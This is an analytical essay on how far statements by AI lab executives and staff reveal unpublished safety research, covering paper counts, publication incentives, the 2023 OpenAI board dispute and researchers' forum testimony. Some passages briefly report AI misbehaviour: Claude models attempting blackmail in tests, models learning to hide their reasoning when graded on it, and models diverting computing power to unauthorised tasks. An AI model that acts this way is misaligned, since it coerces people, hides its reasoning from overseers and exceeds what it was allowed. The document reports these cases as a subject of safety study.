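# Staff and leadership testimony as evidence about undisclosed safety work at AI labs

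## What outsiders can and cannot see of a lab's safety work

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of them employ people to make the models safer. Besides writing research papers, these safety staff test models before release, build filters and monitoring systems, investigate incidents, and draft the assessments that executives read before a launch.

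Outsiders see only part of a lab's safety work, and they know about the rest mostly from what insiders tell them. These statements are testimony, meaning that a person or company offers them as a reason to believe something the listener cannot check. The people best placed to testify are a lab's executives and its current and former researchers, and nearly all of them have a stake in what the public concludes.

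### The published record

Papers are the easiest part of a lab's safety work to count. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), researchers at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counted them for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on "safe AI development", which they defined as building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks. They looked through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for keywords in titles. They included a paper if the company's site carried it or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation.

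Of the 80 papers, 31 were about better ways to train models on human judgements, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to use a model's internal numbers to work out what it is computing. Another 10 were about robustness (keeping a model's behaviour acceptable on strange or hostile inputs), and 9 were about tests for dangerous properties. None were about "control", which means preventing damage by a model that works against its developer, or about risks from AI systems interacting with one another.

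The zeros need careful reading because, as the three researchers point out, DeepMind had published work on interacting AI systems that fell outside their search rules. When *IAPS*, a forum post by Stein-Perlman (2024), drew attention to the count, Arthur Conmy of DeepMind's interpretability team replied that the data left out about half of his team's output for the period. One of the three researchers answered that the missing papers had neither the right keywords nor a link on DeepMind's site. He also explained that they had counted some informal Anthropic updates because Anthropic's site labelled them papers. Comparable DeepMind blog posts did not qualify, so part of the gap between the labs comes from differences in what each calls a paper.

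All of that concerns published work. Delaney and colleagues say that their method leaves out unpublished research, and they call this potentially a significant limitation. Their total would have been 80 whether the labs had no unpublished projects or a thousand, so its small size is not evidence that most safety research happens outside the top labs, though one reader of the forum post took it that way.

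A newer count also misses unpublished work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, extends a list that Stein-Perlman compiled and runs from 2023 to 31 May 2026. It counts 46 papers relevant to extreme risks from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, 9 from Meta, 4 from Alibaba Cloud, and none from xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral or the Chinese company Z.ai. Between 2024 and 2025 Anthropic's yearly figure rose from 11 to 20 while OpenAI's fell from 12 to 9, but outsiders cannot tell from these figures whether OpenAI did less work or published less of it. The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

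### What the unpublished part contains

Some undisclosed safety work consists of finished papers that a lab holds back. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required authors to persuade several colleagues before publishing. An embargo hides a paper only temporarily, so work that a lab "hasn't published" may still come out later.

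Internal test results are a larger category, and it is less clear how much of them outsiders can see. In its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and its reasoning for each major release. The same passage, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets the company redact or summarise the results to protect intellectual property or safety. Employees can request a summary of the tests and of an internal review group's recommendations, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. An ordinary OpenAI employee may therefore know more than the public but not everything. Full test transcripts would help outside evaluators confirm results and catch bad methods, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that they might also reveal hazardous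 details, and suggests redacting them or restricting their circulation.

Labs also differ in how much they disclose about the safeguards inside their products and company systems. OpenAI has publicly described how a reasoning model reviews the full record of its internal coding agents and raises an alert when they do something suspicious. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it logs all internal use of its models, keeps the logs for at least 30 days and analyses them for abnormal activity, but the institute found no public plan for any of this. The two companies may be doing similar things, but only OpenAI has described its system in enough detail for an outsider to criticise it.

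Failed experiments leave the least public evidence. In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team did publicly discuss what had and had not worked in the field, as it turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Presumably most failed experiments are never written up publicly, and researchers elsewhere repeat them.

Incident findings reach the public when a lab, a victim or an investigator discloses them. OpenAI, for example, reported that it had accidentally graded some released models on their chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out before answering. Grading that text can teach a model to hide its real reasoning, and OpenAI said it had fixed the fault and found no clear sign of harm. Outside investigators are sometimes involved too. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models and reviews labs' risk assessments, lists in its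 *Featured Research* an investigation, dated 26 August 2026, of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Labs share some results only with each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement in March 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information on "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances unique to frontier AI". The full agreement is not public, and *On closed-door AI safety research* found no commitment in what is public to share remedies as well as warnings.

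Surveys of the field do not fill these gaps. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers many research programmes but uses only public information, mainly papers and blog posts. It excludes privately circulated documents, where much discussion takes place.

### Catastrophic risks and everyday harms

"Safety" covers two kinds of work. Catastrophic-risk research deals with loss of control over AI systems, deception by models, and misuse that could kill very many people. Practical safety work deals with everyday harms in products: abuse, self-harm, bias, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Someone who says a lab does a lot of safety work may mean either, and much of the later disagreement among insiders depends on which kind they mean.

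The two paper counts cover almost only catastrophic risks. Delaney and colleagues left out tests for privacy violations, stereotypes and hate speech. They counted research on making a model forget weapons-related knowledge, but not research on making it forget personal data.

Practical work is even harder to see from outside. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which test for things such as fairness and privacy, and that transparency about these models declined in 2025 after improving the year before. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that 4% of corporate AI papers cover high-stakes areas such as persuasion and misinformation, and concludes that corporate labs severely neglect the risks of deployed systems. That may be right, but the share could be just as low if companies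 fixed such problems in their products without publishing papers about it.

Safety work is also hard to separate from commercial work. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it makes chatbots far more useful as well as less offensive, so it is unclear whether to count it as safety work. In the discussion below *On closed-door AI safety research*, its author gives another example. A model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks would alarm a researcher worried about loss of control, and it would also annoy a paying customer.

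### Why a lab might not publish

The most mundane reason labs leave safety work unpublished is the effort of writing it up. A good paper takes weeks to write, and a team under pressure to ship the next model may prefer to apply a result internally and move on. Engineering work that builds on known methods may not seem novel enough to write up, even if many small improvements add up. *On closed-door AI safety research* looks for worse motives but still concludes that reasons of this kind probably explain most of what stays unpublished.

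Most people would accept the risk of misuse as a reason not to publish some safety research. Details of a successful attack on a released model would help the next attacker, so Delaney and colleagues expect robustness research to go unpublished more often than most safety research, whereas interpretability research is relatively harmless to share. Their counts of 10 robustness papers and 19 interpretability papers are therefore weak evidence of how much effort the labs put into each. Some researchers also worry that models trained on papers about misbehaving AI may pick up the misbehaviour.

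Overlap with capabilities is a more ambiguous reason for not publishing safety work. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and publishing it gives competitors and foreign governments the same improvement. A lab can withhold such a technique to avoid speeding up the whole industry or to keep its advantage, and outsiders cannot tell which.

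*On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for withholding important results for commercial gain, for example to be the only lab with a reputation for safety or to comply faster than rivals when regulation tightens. Its best evidence is a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, in which people working on autonomous vehicles described safety knowledge as a private competitive edge. For AI labs, the essay offers only anecdotes, including its author's conversations with current and former staff. A commenter objected that the theory fits practical safety much better than catastrophic risk. Customers will pay for a model that does not embarrass them, but the risk of human extinction falls on everybody whichever vendor they choose, so a lab gains little by keeping a remedy for it secret. The author replied that the two kinds of risk are often hard to separate. The objection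 still seems strong, and if it holds, competition is a poor explanation for secrecy about catastrophic-risk research unless that research also improves the product.

Labs have reputational and legal reasons to withhold bad news in particular. Publishing a problem without a solution invites criticism, as does publishing a safeguard the lab considers too expensive to use. Another commenter recalled that when Anthropic reported that its Claude models had attempted blackmail in tests, news articles vilified Claude, although Anthropic was the lab being open about it. Others in the thread blamed Anthropic's marketing for some of the reaction. Delaney and colleagues observe that a company is more likely to lose a negligence case after an accident if it demonstrably knew how its product might be unsafe. They add that firms may fear that evidence of deceptive models will lead to new regulation.

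If labs leave safety work unpublished mainly because publishing takes effort, the hidden work consists of many minor results, but if lawyers and press officers are the main obstacle, it consists of fewer and more damaging ones.

### Publication, documents and testimony

Outsiders can read what a lab publishes about its safety work and find faults in it, as Conmy did with the 80-paper count. A lab may also show internal documents to a chosen assessor, whose account the public can then read, or someone may simply make a statement about the work.

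METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives readers far more information than a press release would, but the companies it covers partly controlled what it disclosed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to a wide range of non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. They had no right to approve the final report, but they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of that information. METR also says that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment.

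A lab's published safety findings can rest on staff testimony. Anthropic has published a risk report arguing that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out that the model had already reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests, so the finding rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Readers of the report cannot question those employees.

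### What a speaker may be claiming

A statement about unpublished safety work can make any of five claims:

1. Such work exists.
2. There is a certain amount of it.
3. It is of a certain kind, for instance catastrophic-risk research.
4. It is good.
5. The lab holds it back for a certain reason.

Evidence that a lab has undisclosed safety work is rarely evidence of how substantial the work is or why the lab hasn't published it. Z.ai, which had published no strategy for existential risk, told the Future of Life Institute that it had an internal one. A two-page memo would be enough to make that statement true. *On closed-door AI safety research* separates these claims more carefully than most writing on the subject. It opens by expressing confidence that labs keep some safety research internal, and much less confidence about why.

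Listeners tend to confuse the claim that a lab has some undisclosed safety work with the claim that it has a lot. Suppose a research director at a lab says, "There is safety work here that the public never sees." One abandoned experiment would make this true, but nearly everyone will infer a large hidden programme, because they assume a director would not bother to mention a single abandoned experiment. The director has not lied, and no later disclosure could show the remark to be false. How much the remark should change anyone's estimate of the programme's size depends on how likely the director would be to make it if the programme were small.

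Claims about how much of a lab's safety work is unpublished also depend on the unit of measurement. Imagine a lab with 60 safety researchers that completes ten research projects in a year and publishes seven. Most of its projects are public. But those seven occupied only 15 people, while the other 45 spent the year on product filters, pre-release tests and the three internal projects, so most of the staff time went into unpublished work. Most of the computing power may still have gone into public work, if one published project used more than everything else combined. An employee who says "most of our safety work is unpublished" and a colleague who says the opposite could both be telling the truth.

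People usually care about how important a lab's safety work is, but importance is harder to measure than anything else about it. Stein-Perlman planned to use his *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, which covered only public papers, to compare labs by having safety researchers score each paper for quality. He set the plan aside for the time being, largely because he expected to struggle to find scorers. He also thought that a smaller lab deserved more credit for the same output, but found lab size too hard to measure.

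## What lab leaders say about safety work they have not published

A lab's leaders know more about its unpublished safety work than almost anyone, and they often speak in public. Anthropic says that it exists largely because safety research needs access to the most advanced models, yet its leaders have mostly said that they publish their safety work, rather than boasting about work that outsiders cannot see.

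### Anthropic's claim to publish

Anthropic's strategy statement, *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), gives the company's motto as "show, don't tell" and describes a steady stream of safety-oriented research. It divides the company's research into capabilities (making models better at any task), "alignment capabilities" (training methods that make models more helpful and honest) and "alignment science" (finding out whether those methods work). Anthropic generally withholds capabilities research because it does not want to speed up the field. The post applies this rule only to capabilities research, so a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic publishes everything else.

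Chris Olah, a co-founder, corrected that impression in a forum discussion of the post. A commenter noted that a Stanford lab had drawn on Anthropic's interpretability research to design a more efficient kind of language model, and asked whether some safety research should stay private for that reason. Olah replied that Anthropic did not consider any research area "blanket safe to publish". He wrote that the company weighed each release's expected safety benefit against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and had a formal review procedure for difficult cases. He would not explain in detail what the company considered safe to publish, because he thought that would be irresponsible.

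Olah claimed that Anthropic holds back some work because publishing it would help people build more powerful models. Outsiders could hardly have disproved this, because they don't know how Anthropic weighs each case, and any pattern of publishing would be consistent with the claim. The claim about a review procedure is more definite, and an employee who had submitted a sensitive paper would know whether the procedure exists.

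Anthropic's leaders were less careful on podcasts. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said "we publish our safety research". Olah said that Anthropic planned to share its safety work with the world and did not "want to hoard safety knowledge". Stein-Perlman, who compiled the paper lists, quoted both remarks in 2024, so they date from that year or earlier. Listeners probably take Amodei to mean that Anthropic publishes all its safety research. One finished project that the company withheld would disprove that claim, but only an insider could reveal one. If she meant only that Anthropic regularly publishes some of its safety research, its papers already prove her right.

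Nick Joseph, another co-founder, who ran the team that trains Anthropic's base models, made the claim at greatest length. On 30 May 2024 he spoke to Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. Wiblin asked whether good safety techniques might get stuck inside Anthropic while other companies built the most capable models. Joseph answered that Anthropic publishes its safety research, and imagined telling rivals, "Here's all the safety research we've done." Soon afterwards he undercut the word "all" by saying that results are confidential until the company publishes them, and that time spent spreading results is time taken from getting new ones. He also mentioned an interpretability paper that left out details of the commercial model it studied. Stein-Perlman thought that Joseph's claim seemed false but that, on a podcast, this was "not so bad".

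Joseph's testimony was stronger when he talked about work close to his own. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, its rulebook for severe risks, required tests for dangerous abilities at intervals during training. Wiblin raised the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's criticism that the policy left too small a margin for error. Joseph replied that Anthropic had run the process on its model Claude 3 partway through training, and that the improvement from Claude 2 to Claude 3 was bigger than the gap the policy allowed. He added that the exact size of such improvements was confidential. Joseph's team trained the model, so his colleagues could have contradicted his claim that these tests took place, and the records of the training run would show whether it was true. His phrase "all the safety research" is too vague to check against any record.

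### An inference from five papers

Later in 2024 Stein-Perlman compared remarks like these with what Anthropic had published. He wrote that the company had a huge safety team but had published only about five papers that year plus a report on testing, so it probably had "lots of safety research it's not publishing". He guessed that the unpublished work included scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise models that outperform them), resistance to hostile inputs, and methods of blocking misuse while a model is running. He argued that withholding commercially valuable research would make sense for a company that put winning the race ahead of helping every lab to be safe, but he found it baffling to withhold research with no commercial value.

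Stein-Perlman's inference depends heavily on how one counts papers and how much work one assumes each paper takes. The Future of Life Institute's list credits Anthropic with 11 papers for all of 2024. Suppose the safety team had 100 people and a serious paper took ten of them a year. Five papers would account for half the team's time, leaving a lot of unpublished work, but 11 would account for more time than the whole team had. He also had no way to subtract the staff who were building filters and running pre-release tests.

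People who replied to Stein-Perlman offered more innocent explanations. One had heard that Anthropic was short of people with enough context and discretion to approve papers that were probably fine to publish. This commenter believed that account, but would not have been surprised if Anthropic was also slow to publish when doing so would hurt its competitive position more. Another pointed to the risk of misuse and added that in extreme cases a paper's title alone could reveal an attack. A third thought that good research takes time and asked whether Stein-Perlman had an inside source.

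The danger of misuse hardly explains why a lab would not publish its methods of supervising models. A shortage of reviewers could explain it, but that explanation reached the forum as hearsay and is the most comfortable one for Anthropic. One participant gave a 17% chance that in four years he would find it "pretty obviously clear" that Anthropic had strategically held back alignment research to win the race. He set the number low because he expected the question to still be murky then.

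Anthropic published more papers in 2025, and by 2026 it was also issuing risk reports. Its leaders' claim that they publish therefore fits the record better than it did in 2024, although nobody outside the company knows how much the unpublished work grew in that time.

### Claims from the other labs

It is hard to find public claims by leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI that their lab has a large body of unpublished safety research. The closest is a claim about resources. In a 2024 letter, OpenAI told US senators that it was keeping a promise to devote at least 20% of its computing power to safety work across the company. *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform* complained that the letter ignored all the important questions and instead bragged about loosely related "safety" work. Google's statements about testing Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's about testing Grok 4 concerned only those releases.

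Lab leaders may rarely claim to have a lot of secret safety research because people would ask why the company doesn't share it. Fear of misuse would be only a partial answer, and commercial advantage would be an embarrassing one. Leaders can get the same credit by claiming to be open, without having to explain why they keep research secret.

Outsiders know that some of this work exists. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, reports that every frontier lab now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing. Google DeepMind has released a large open set of interpretability tools, so outsiders can judge some of its team's work. xAI had no relevant papers in the Future of Life Institute's count, so outsiders know little about its research beyond the fact that people are employed to do it.

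Several leaders have volunteered what their labs lack, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* collects examples from September 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a blog post that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that his company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents but was working on one.

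These statements go against the interests of the speakers or their companies, so they are usually more believable than boasts. Pachocki and Hubinger presumably know about the main unpublished safety projects at their own companies, so it is hard to believe that either company has a secret solution. Pachocki's "no lab" also covers other companies, whose unpublished work he can't see. Neither man said how much unpublished safety work there is, and a lab could have hundreds of unpublished projects and still have no plan for superintelligence.

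Such warnings can also serve a lab's interests, since warning that the technology is dangerously powerful advertises it, and a call for everyone to slow down would restrain competitors. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Ball's admission is harder to dismiss because it concerns a specific document, and anyone at OpenAI who had seen such a policy could have contradicted him.

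### Safe Superintelligence

Outsiders must rely almost entirely on a leader's word about safety work at Safe Superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in 2024 with the stated plan to build a safe superintelligence and release no other product first. The company does not appear to have published any safety papers, and the Future of Life Institute's index does not cover it.

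The company in effect claims, through its name and founding announcement, to do safety work on catastrophic risks, but this doesn't establish how much work it does or how good that work is. It has no product to test or paper to criticise, so an outsider could show the claim to be false only if staff talked or documents leaked. We would expect the same silence from a serious secret programme and from an ordinary AI company. Its funding is weak evidence of safety work, since investors could profit from a capable model whether or not much safety research went into it.

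Sutskever's own history shows how hard it is to judge a lab leader. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2023 he sent secret memos to three fellow members of OpenAI's board, after weeks of discussion about whether Sam Altman, the chief executive, was fit to run the company. Sutskever had worked alongside Altman for years before he came to doubt Altman's fitness, and outsiders have far less evidence than that for judging Sutskever.

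### What leaders gain and what restrains them

A reputation for safety helps a lab recruit. Joseph made his remarks about publishing just after Wiblin invited him to make the case for working at Anthropic. He told 80,000 Hours that he had himself applied to OpenAI three times because he thought it had by far the best safety research. About eight months after he joined, the leaders of its safety team left, most of them to start Anthropic, and he followed.

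Leaders also want regulators and investors to trust them. A government that believes companies are already doing safety work has less reason to require audits. Investors may like to hear that a company is unlikely to cause a disaster, but may be less keen to fund costly research that brings in no revenue. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 strategy post, Matuschak objected that the post did not really discuss the incentives of founders, funders or employees. He thought all of them would face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a company claiming it would resist needed to explain how.

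Securities law restrains some of these statements. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company submits to US regulators before selling shares to the public, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, observed that the company's messaging to investors differed from its other rhetoric. Investors can sue over a false statement in an S-1 if it concerns something important to the value of the shares. The threat of a lawsuit works best on specific claims, such as the number of safety staff or the share of computing power they receive. US courts generally treat vague optimism as sales talk, so a chief executive who says the company takes safety very seriously runs little legal risk. Most such remarks have no consequences for the speaker, and listeners cannot verify them.

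Employees are another restraint on what leaders say in interviews, because some of them know the truth. Joseph said that he and his team would refuse to train a model in breach of the scaling policy, and he pointed to whistleblower-type protections. This check depends on staff being willing to speak, and a former OpenAI director has said that many employees there were not.

### Altman and the 2023 board

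OpenAI's board had a right to information that podcast listeners don't have. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the company's charter allowed the board to halt work on artificial general intelligence. Its members included Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, citing a lack of candour with it. He returned within days, and Toner resigned.

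The board gave almost no details when it fired Sam Altman. Toner supplied some on a TED podcast in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports her remark that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. According to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. If she is right, Altman misdescribed undisclosed safety work to the people whose job was to oversee it. The public would have even less protection against such misstatements, because it cannot dismiss him or demand documents.

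Toner had a stake in the dispute. Altman had tried to remove her from the board, and she had to defend a decision that failed. But other evidence supports part of her account. She said that executives had brought the board screenshots and other documentation. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Farrow and Marantz confirmed in their article that Sutskever compiled seventy pages of Slack messages as part of the case against Altman and his deputy. The public has not seen the messages. Mowshowitz found the article mostly fair, though he thought it sometimes framed events to look suspicious.

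Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied for OpenAI that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had concluded the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. That does not contradict Toner. Directors can dismiss a chief executive because they no longer believe him, without thinking that any product is unsafe, and Toner gave loss of trust as the reason in the SRF interview *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*. Taylor's summary also does not settle whether Altman's statements about safety processes were accurate. OpenAI did not release WilmerHale's report to its employees, the press or the public, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account of it.

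Many OpenAI employees wanted Altman back, but their support is weak evidence about his candour either way. Toner attributed it to fear, saying employees had seen him retaliate against critics. They also had ordinary reasons to want the company to survive.

### Whether to rely on a leader's word

Toner's broader argument does not depend on Altman being dishonest. On The Verge's podcast Decoder in November 2026, she said that if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, we are in rather bad shape. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that she wants different structures that involve more people and perspectives, and that she would "of course" vote to dismiss Altman again.

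She had given the reasoning that September in a radio interview included in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She argued that every company will say it wants to develop AI the right way, but each has a competitor close behind. There is no settled science of how to do it safely, so all of them are improvising. A leader can therefore be sincere and still be wrong about how good the company's safety work is. She proposed to SRF that companies disclose more and admit independent testers to check whether they do what they claim.

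The best case for believing the leaders is that they have acted somewhat against their own interests. OpenAI delayed the release of its latest model in September 2026 over safety concerns and paused testing and training, which Toner called a good decision. Chief executives have also kept warning about the dangers of their own products, although those warnings alarm the public. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* describes the executives as more convinced than ever that powerful AI will arrive within a few years. But this evidence supports their sincerity about the risks more than it supports any particular claim about unpublished work.

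Joseph agreed with Wiblin that he would feel more comfortable if an outside body judged whether a model was safe enough, and he didn't regard company policies as a replacement for regulation. But he raised a more difficult point for Toner when he pointed out that a test for dangerous abilities is only as good as the researcher's effort to bring them out, and that a half-hearted attempt can make a dangerous model look safe. Rules and auditors cannot supply that effort, so he wanted both committed staff and outside constraints. In 2024 he thought there were no established auditors whom everyone trusted to do the job.

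By the end of 2026, the companies had begun to offer some checks. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators", meaning outside assessors who work inside a lab with access to some of its internal material. He also notes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out what AI legislation should include and listed steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. An embedded evaluator with enough access could find out whether Anthropic's review procedure exists, or whether the tests of Claude 3 took place when Joseph said they did. It would be much harder to judge whether the researchers running those tests had tried hard enough.

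## What current and former staff say about how much goes unpublished

A few people who build and test models have said publicly how much of their lab's safety work goes unpublished. The most quoted statement is from Calvin French-Owen, a software engineer who left OpenAI in the summer of 2025 and three weeks later posted *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), a long account of the company's culture. In one paragraph he wrote that many people there were developing safety systems, that most of the work "isn't published", and that OpenAI "really should do more to get it out there".

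### What French-Owen could see

French-Owen, who had co-founded the software company Segment, joined OpenAI in May 2024 and stayed for a little over a year. He worked on products, and spent his last three months helping to launch Codex, a coding agent that a team of about 17 people built in seven weeks. OpenAI grew from about 1,000 people to more than 3,000 during that time, so by the end he had been there longer than roughly 70% of his colleagues, though this doesn't show how well he knew the safety teams.

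He wrote that the safety work he saw was mostly about "practical risks", and listed hate speech, abuse, political bias, bioweapons, self-harm and prompt injection. He contrasted these with "theoretical" risks, such as power-seeking by AI systems or an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. He said some people were definitely working on the theoretical risks, but those risks were not the focus.

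French-Owen's job may explain part of that impression. An engineer launching a coding agent with internet access has to deal with colleagues who worry about prompt injection and abuse, because those problems can hold up a launch, but has much less reason to meet someone who studies whether future models will seek power. OpenAI was also secretive, and its Slack workspaces had different permissions, so he may not have seen everything the safety teams wrote to one another. He allowed for this, calling his view a "little window" into a big place.

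He lost little by speaking. He reported no personal drama in his departure, praised the company warmly and thought he might go back. He also presented his remarks on safety as a correction to the impression people get from Mowshowitz's blog and from LessWrong, a discussion forum where many members worry about catastrophic risk from AI. His claim that a lot of the work is unpublished supports that correction, because it gives readers a reason to think better of OpenAI than its papers would justify. But he also criticised OpenAI for not releasing the work, which an engineer who only wanted to flatter the company could have left out.

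French-Owen is more likely to have been sincere than to have known how much went unpublished. To say that most of the work is unpublished, he needed a rough idea of how much there was and how much had been published, and he gave no figures for either. He probably saw many colleagues building filters and monitoring systems and knew that few of them wrote papers. If so, his "most" refers to people's time and might not be true of research projects.

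### A serving researcher's answer

Rauno Arike quoted the paragraph on LessWrong and asked what was stopping OpenAI from publishing. Two people who had worked on safety there replied. *On closed-door AI safety research* identifies them as Leo Gao, who was still at OpenAI, and Steven Adler, who had left.

Gao wrote that "most of the x-risk relevant research done at openai is published". "X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. He said the unpublished work was usually on practical risks and that there wasn't that much x-risk research at OpenAI.

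Gao was better placed than French-Owen to judge this part of the work. He is an alignment researcher, meaning he studies how to make models do what people intend, and he had been publishing such research at OpenAI since at least 2022. Researchers in a small field also tend to know what their colleagues are working on. But OpenAI was paying his salary when he wrote, and the claim that most x-risk research gets published helps the company by clearing it of the charge that it hoards this research.

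Gao's remark that there isn't much x-risk research is less convenient for OpenAI. An employee gains nothing at work by telling a forum full of critics that his employer does little research on the risk they care about most. But people who work on a neglected problem often say that too few others do, and Gao had chosen to work on this one. The programme was probably small by his standards, but an outsider might not have called it small.

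### How both statements can be true

French-Owen's "most of the work isn't published" and Gao's "most is published" can both be true, because French-Owen was talking about all safety work and Gao about one part of it. Suppose OpenAI does 100 units of safety work in a year, measured in staff time. If it publishes 15 of the 85 units on practical risks and 12 of the 15 on catastrophic risks, it publishes most of its work on catastrophic risks but only 27 units overall.

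| | Units of work | Published | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical risks | 85 | 15 | 70 |
| Catastrophic risks | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 73 |

In this example, French-Owen is right because 73 of the 100 units are unpublished. Gao is also right that OpenAI publishes most of its catastrophic-risk research (12 of 15 units), that there isn't much of it, and that the unpublished work is mostly practical. An outsider who read only French-Owen's paragraph might imagine a big secret programme on superintelligence, but only three units of catastrophic-risk research are unpublished.

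The numbers are invented, but both statements could also be true with a wide range of other numbers. For both to hold, OpenAI must publish less than half of its practical work, and practical work must be a large enough share of the total to pull down the average publication rate. At the table's publication rates, French-Owen's claim would be true until catastrophic-risk research made up slightly more than half of all safety work. He and Gao agree that the true share is much lower.

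Their categories don't quite match, though. French-Owen listed bioweapons as a practical risk, while researchers who study catastrophic risk usually count mass-casualty weapons as part of their subject. Suppose that 20 of the 85 practical units went on stopping models from helping with bioweapons, and that OpenAI published 3 of them. Moving those 20 units into the catastrophic category would bring it to 35 units, of which OpenAI published 15, or 43%. Gao's claim would then be false, although nothing at OpenAI had changed. Gao did not say in the thread whether he counted bioweapons work as x-risk research. Labs also have good reason to keep this work secret.

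French-Owen's sentence is slightly ambiguous too. His complaint makes most sense as a comment on all the work of the people who develop safety systems, since he opened the paragraph by talking about all of them. But it comes straight after his remarks about theoretical risks, so "the work" could conceivably mean only research on those. In that case he and Gao would flatly disagree, and Gao would be the better witness.

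### Pressure against publishing

Gao and Adler disagreed about whether OpenAI discouraged publication. Gao said he had never encountered pushback when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. Adler, a safety researcher and programme manager at OpenAI from 2020 to 2024, replied that he had, "in a few different projects and contexts unfortunately".

Adler no longer needed OpenAI's approval when he wrote this, and he had seen several projects. He didn't name them, so nobody outside OpenAI can check his account. "Pushback" could mean anything from an awkward meeting to a ban, and he didn't say whether the papers eventually came out.

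Gao qualified this account, saying that people he trusted had told him of other cases and that there had probably been "a bunch" in which OpenAI really did block someone from publishing about existential risk. He thought he had been lucky, and described himself as far more willing than most people to ignore incentives. He expected fewer promotions and less respect for doing the alignment work he considered important, and guessed that such disincentives would make OpenAI a vastly less pleasant place for most people who tried to do the same. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes his warning that his not feeling pressured "does not necessarily mean the average person at openai would agree".

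That is stronger evidence than his original answer, because he was publicly correcting himself in a way that made his employer look worse, while still working there. However, his account of blocked papers is second-hand and may include cases that Adler also had in mind.

Gao's point about incentives also changes how we should read his claim that most x-risk research gets published. If people expect to be promoted less for working on a subject, many will choose another, and the research they would have done won't count as unpublished because it never exists. A lab could publish every paper its staff write on catastrophic risk and still have discouraged most of the research they might have done. Gao suggested that the main problem was weak incentives to do x-risk research, not blocked papers.

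### Private interviews at OpenAI and Anthropic

*On closed-door AI safety research* also reports private answers from current and former staff. Only four of them comment on publication, and none is named. The author, who was then on a training programme for AI safety researchers, warns that the results are neither thorough nor perfectly balanced.

Two of the four had left OpenAI. A former policy researcher said that publishing had become harder over several years, with more requirements to meet before approval, and that it was "much harder to publish things in policy" if a paper described a problem without offering a solution. A former member of the technical staff said that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people and later disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. The same person said that breakthroughs tended to spread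 informally. If so, researchers at other labs may know about some results that the public has never seen.

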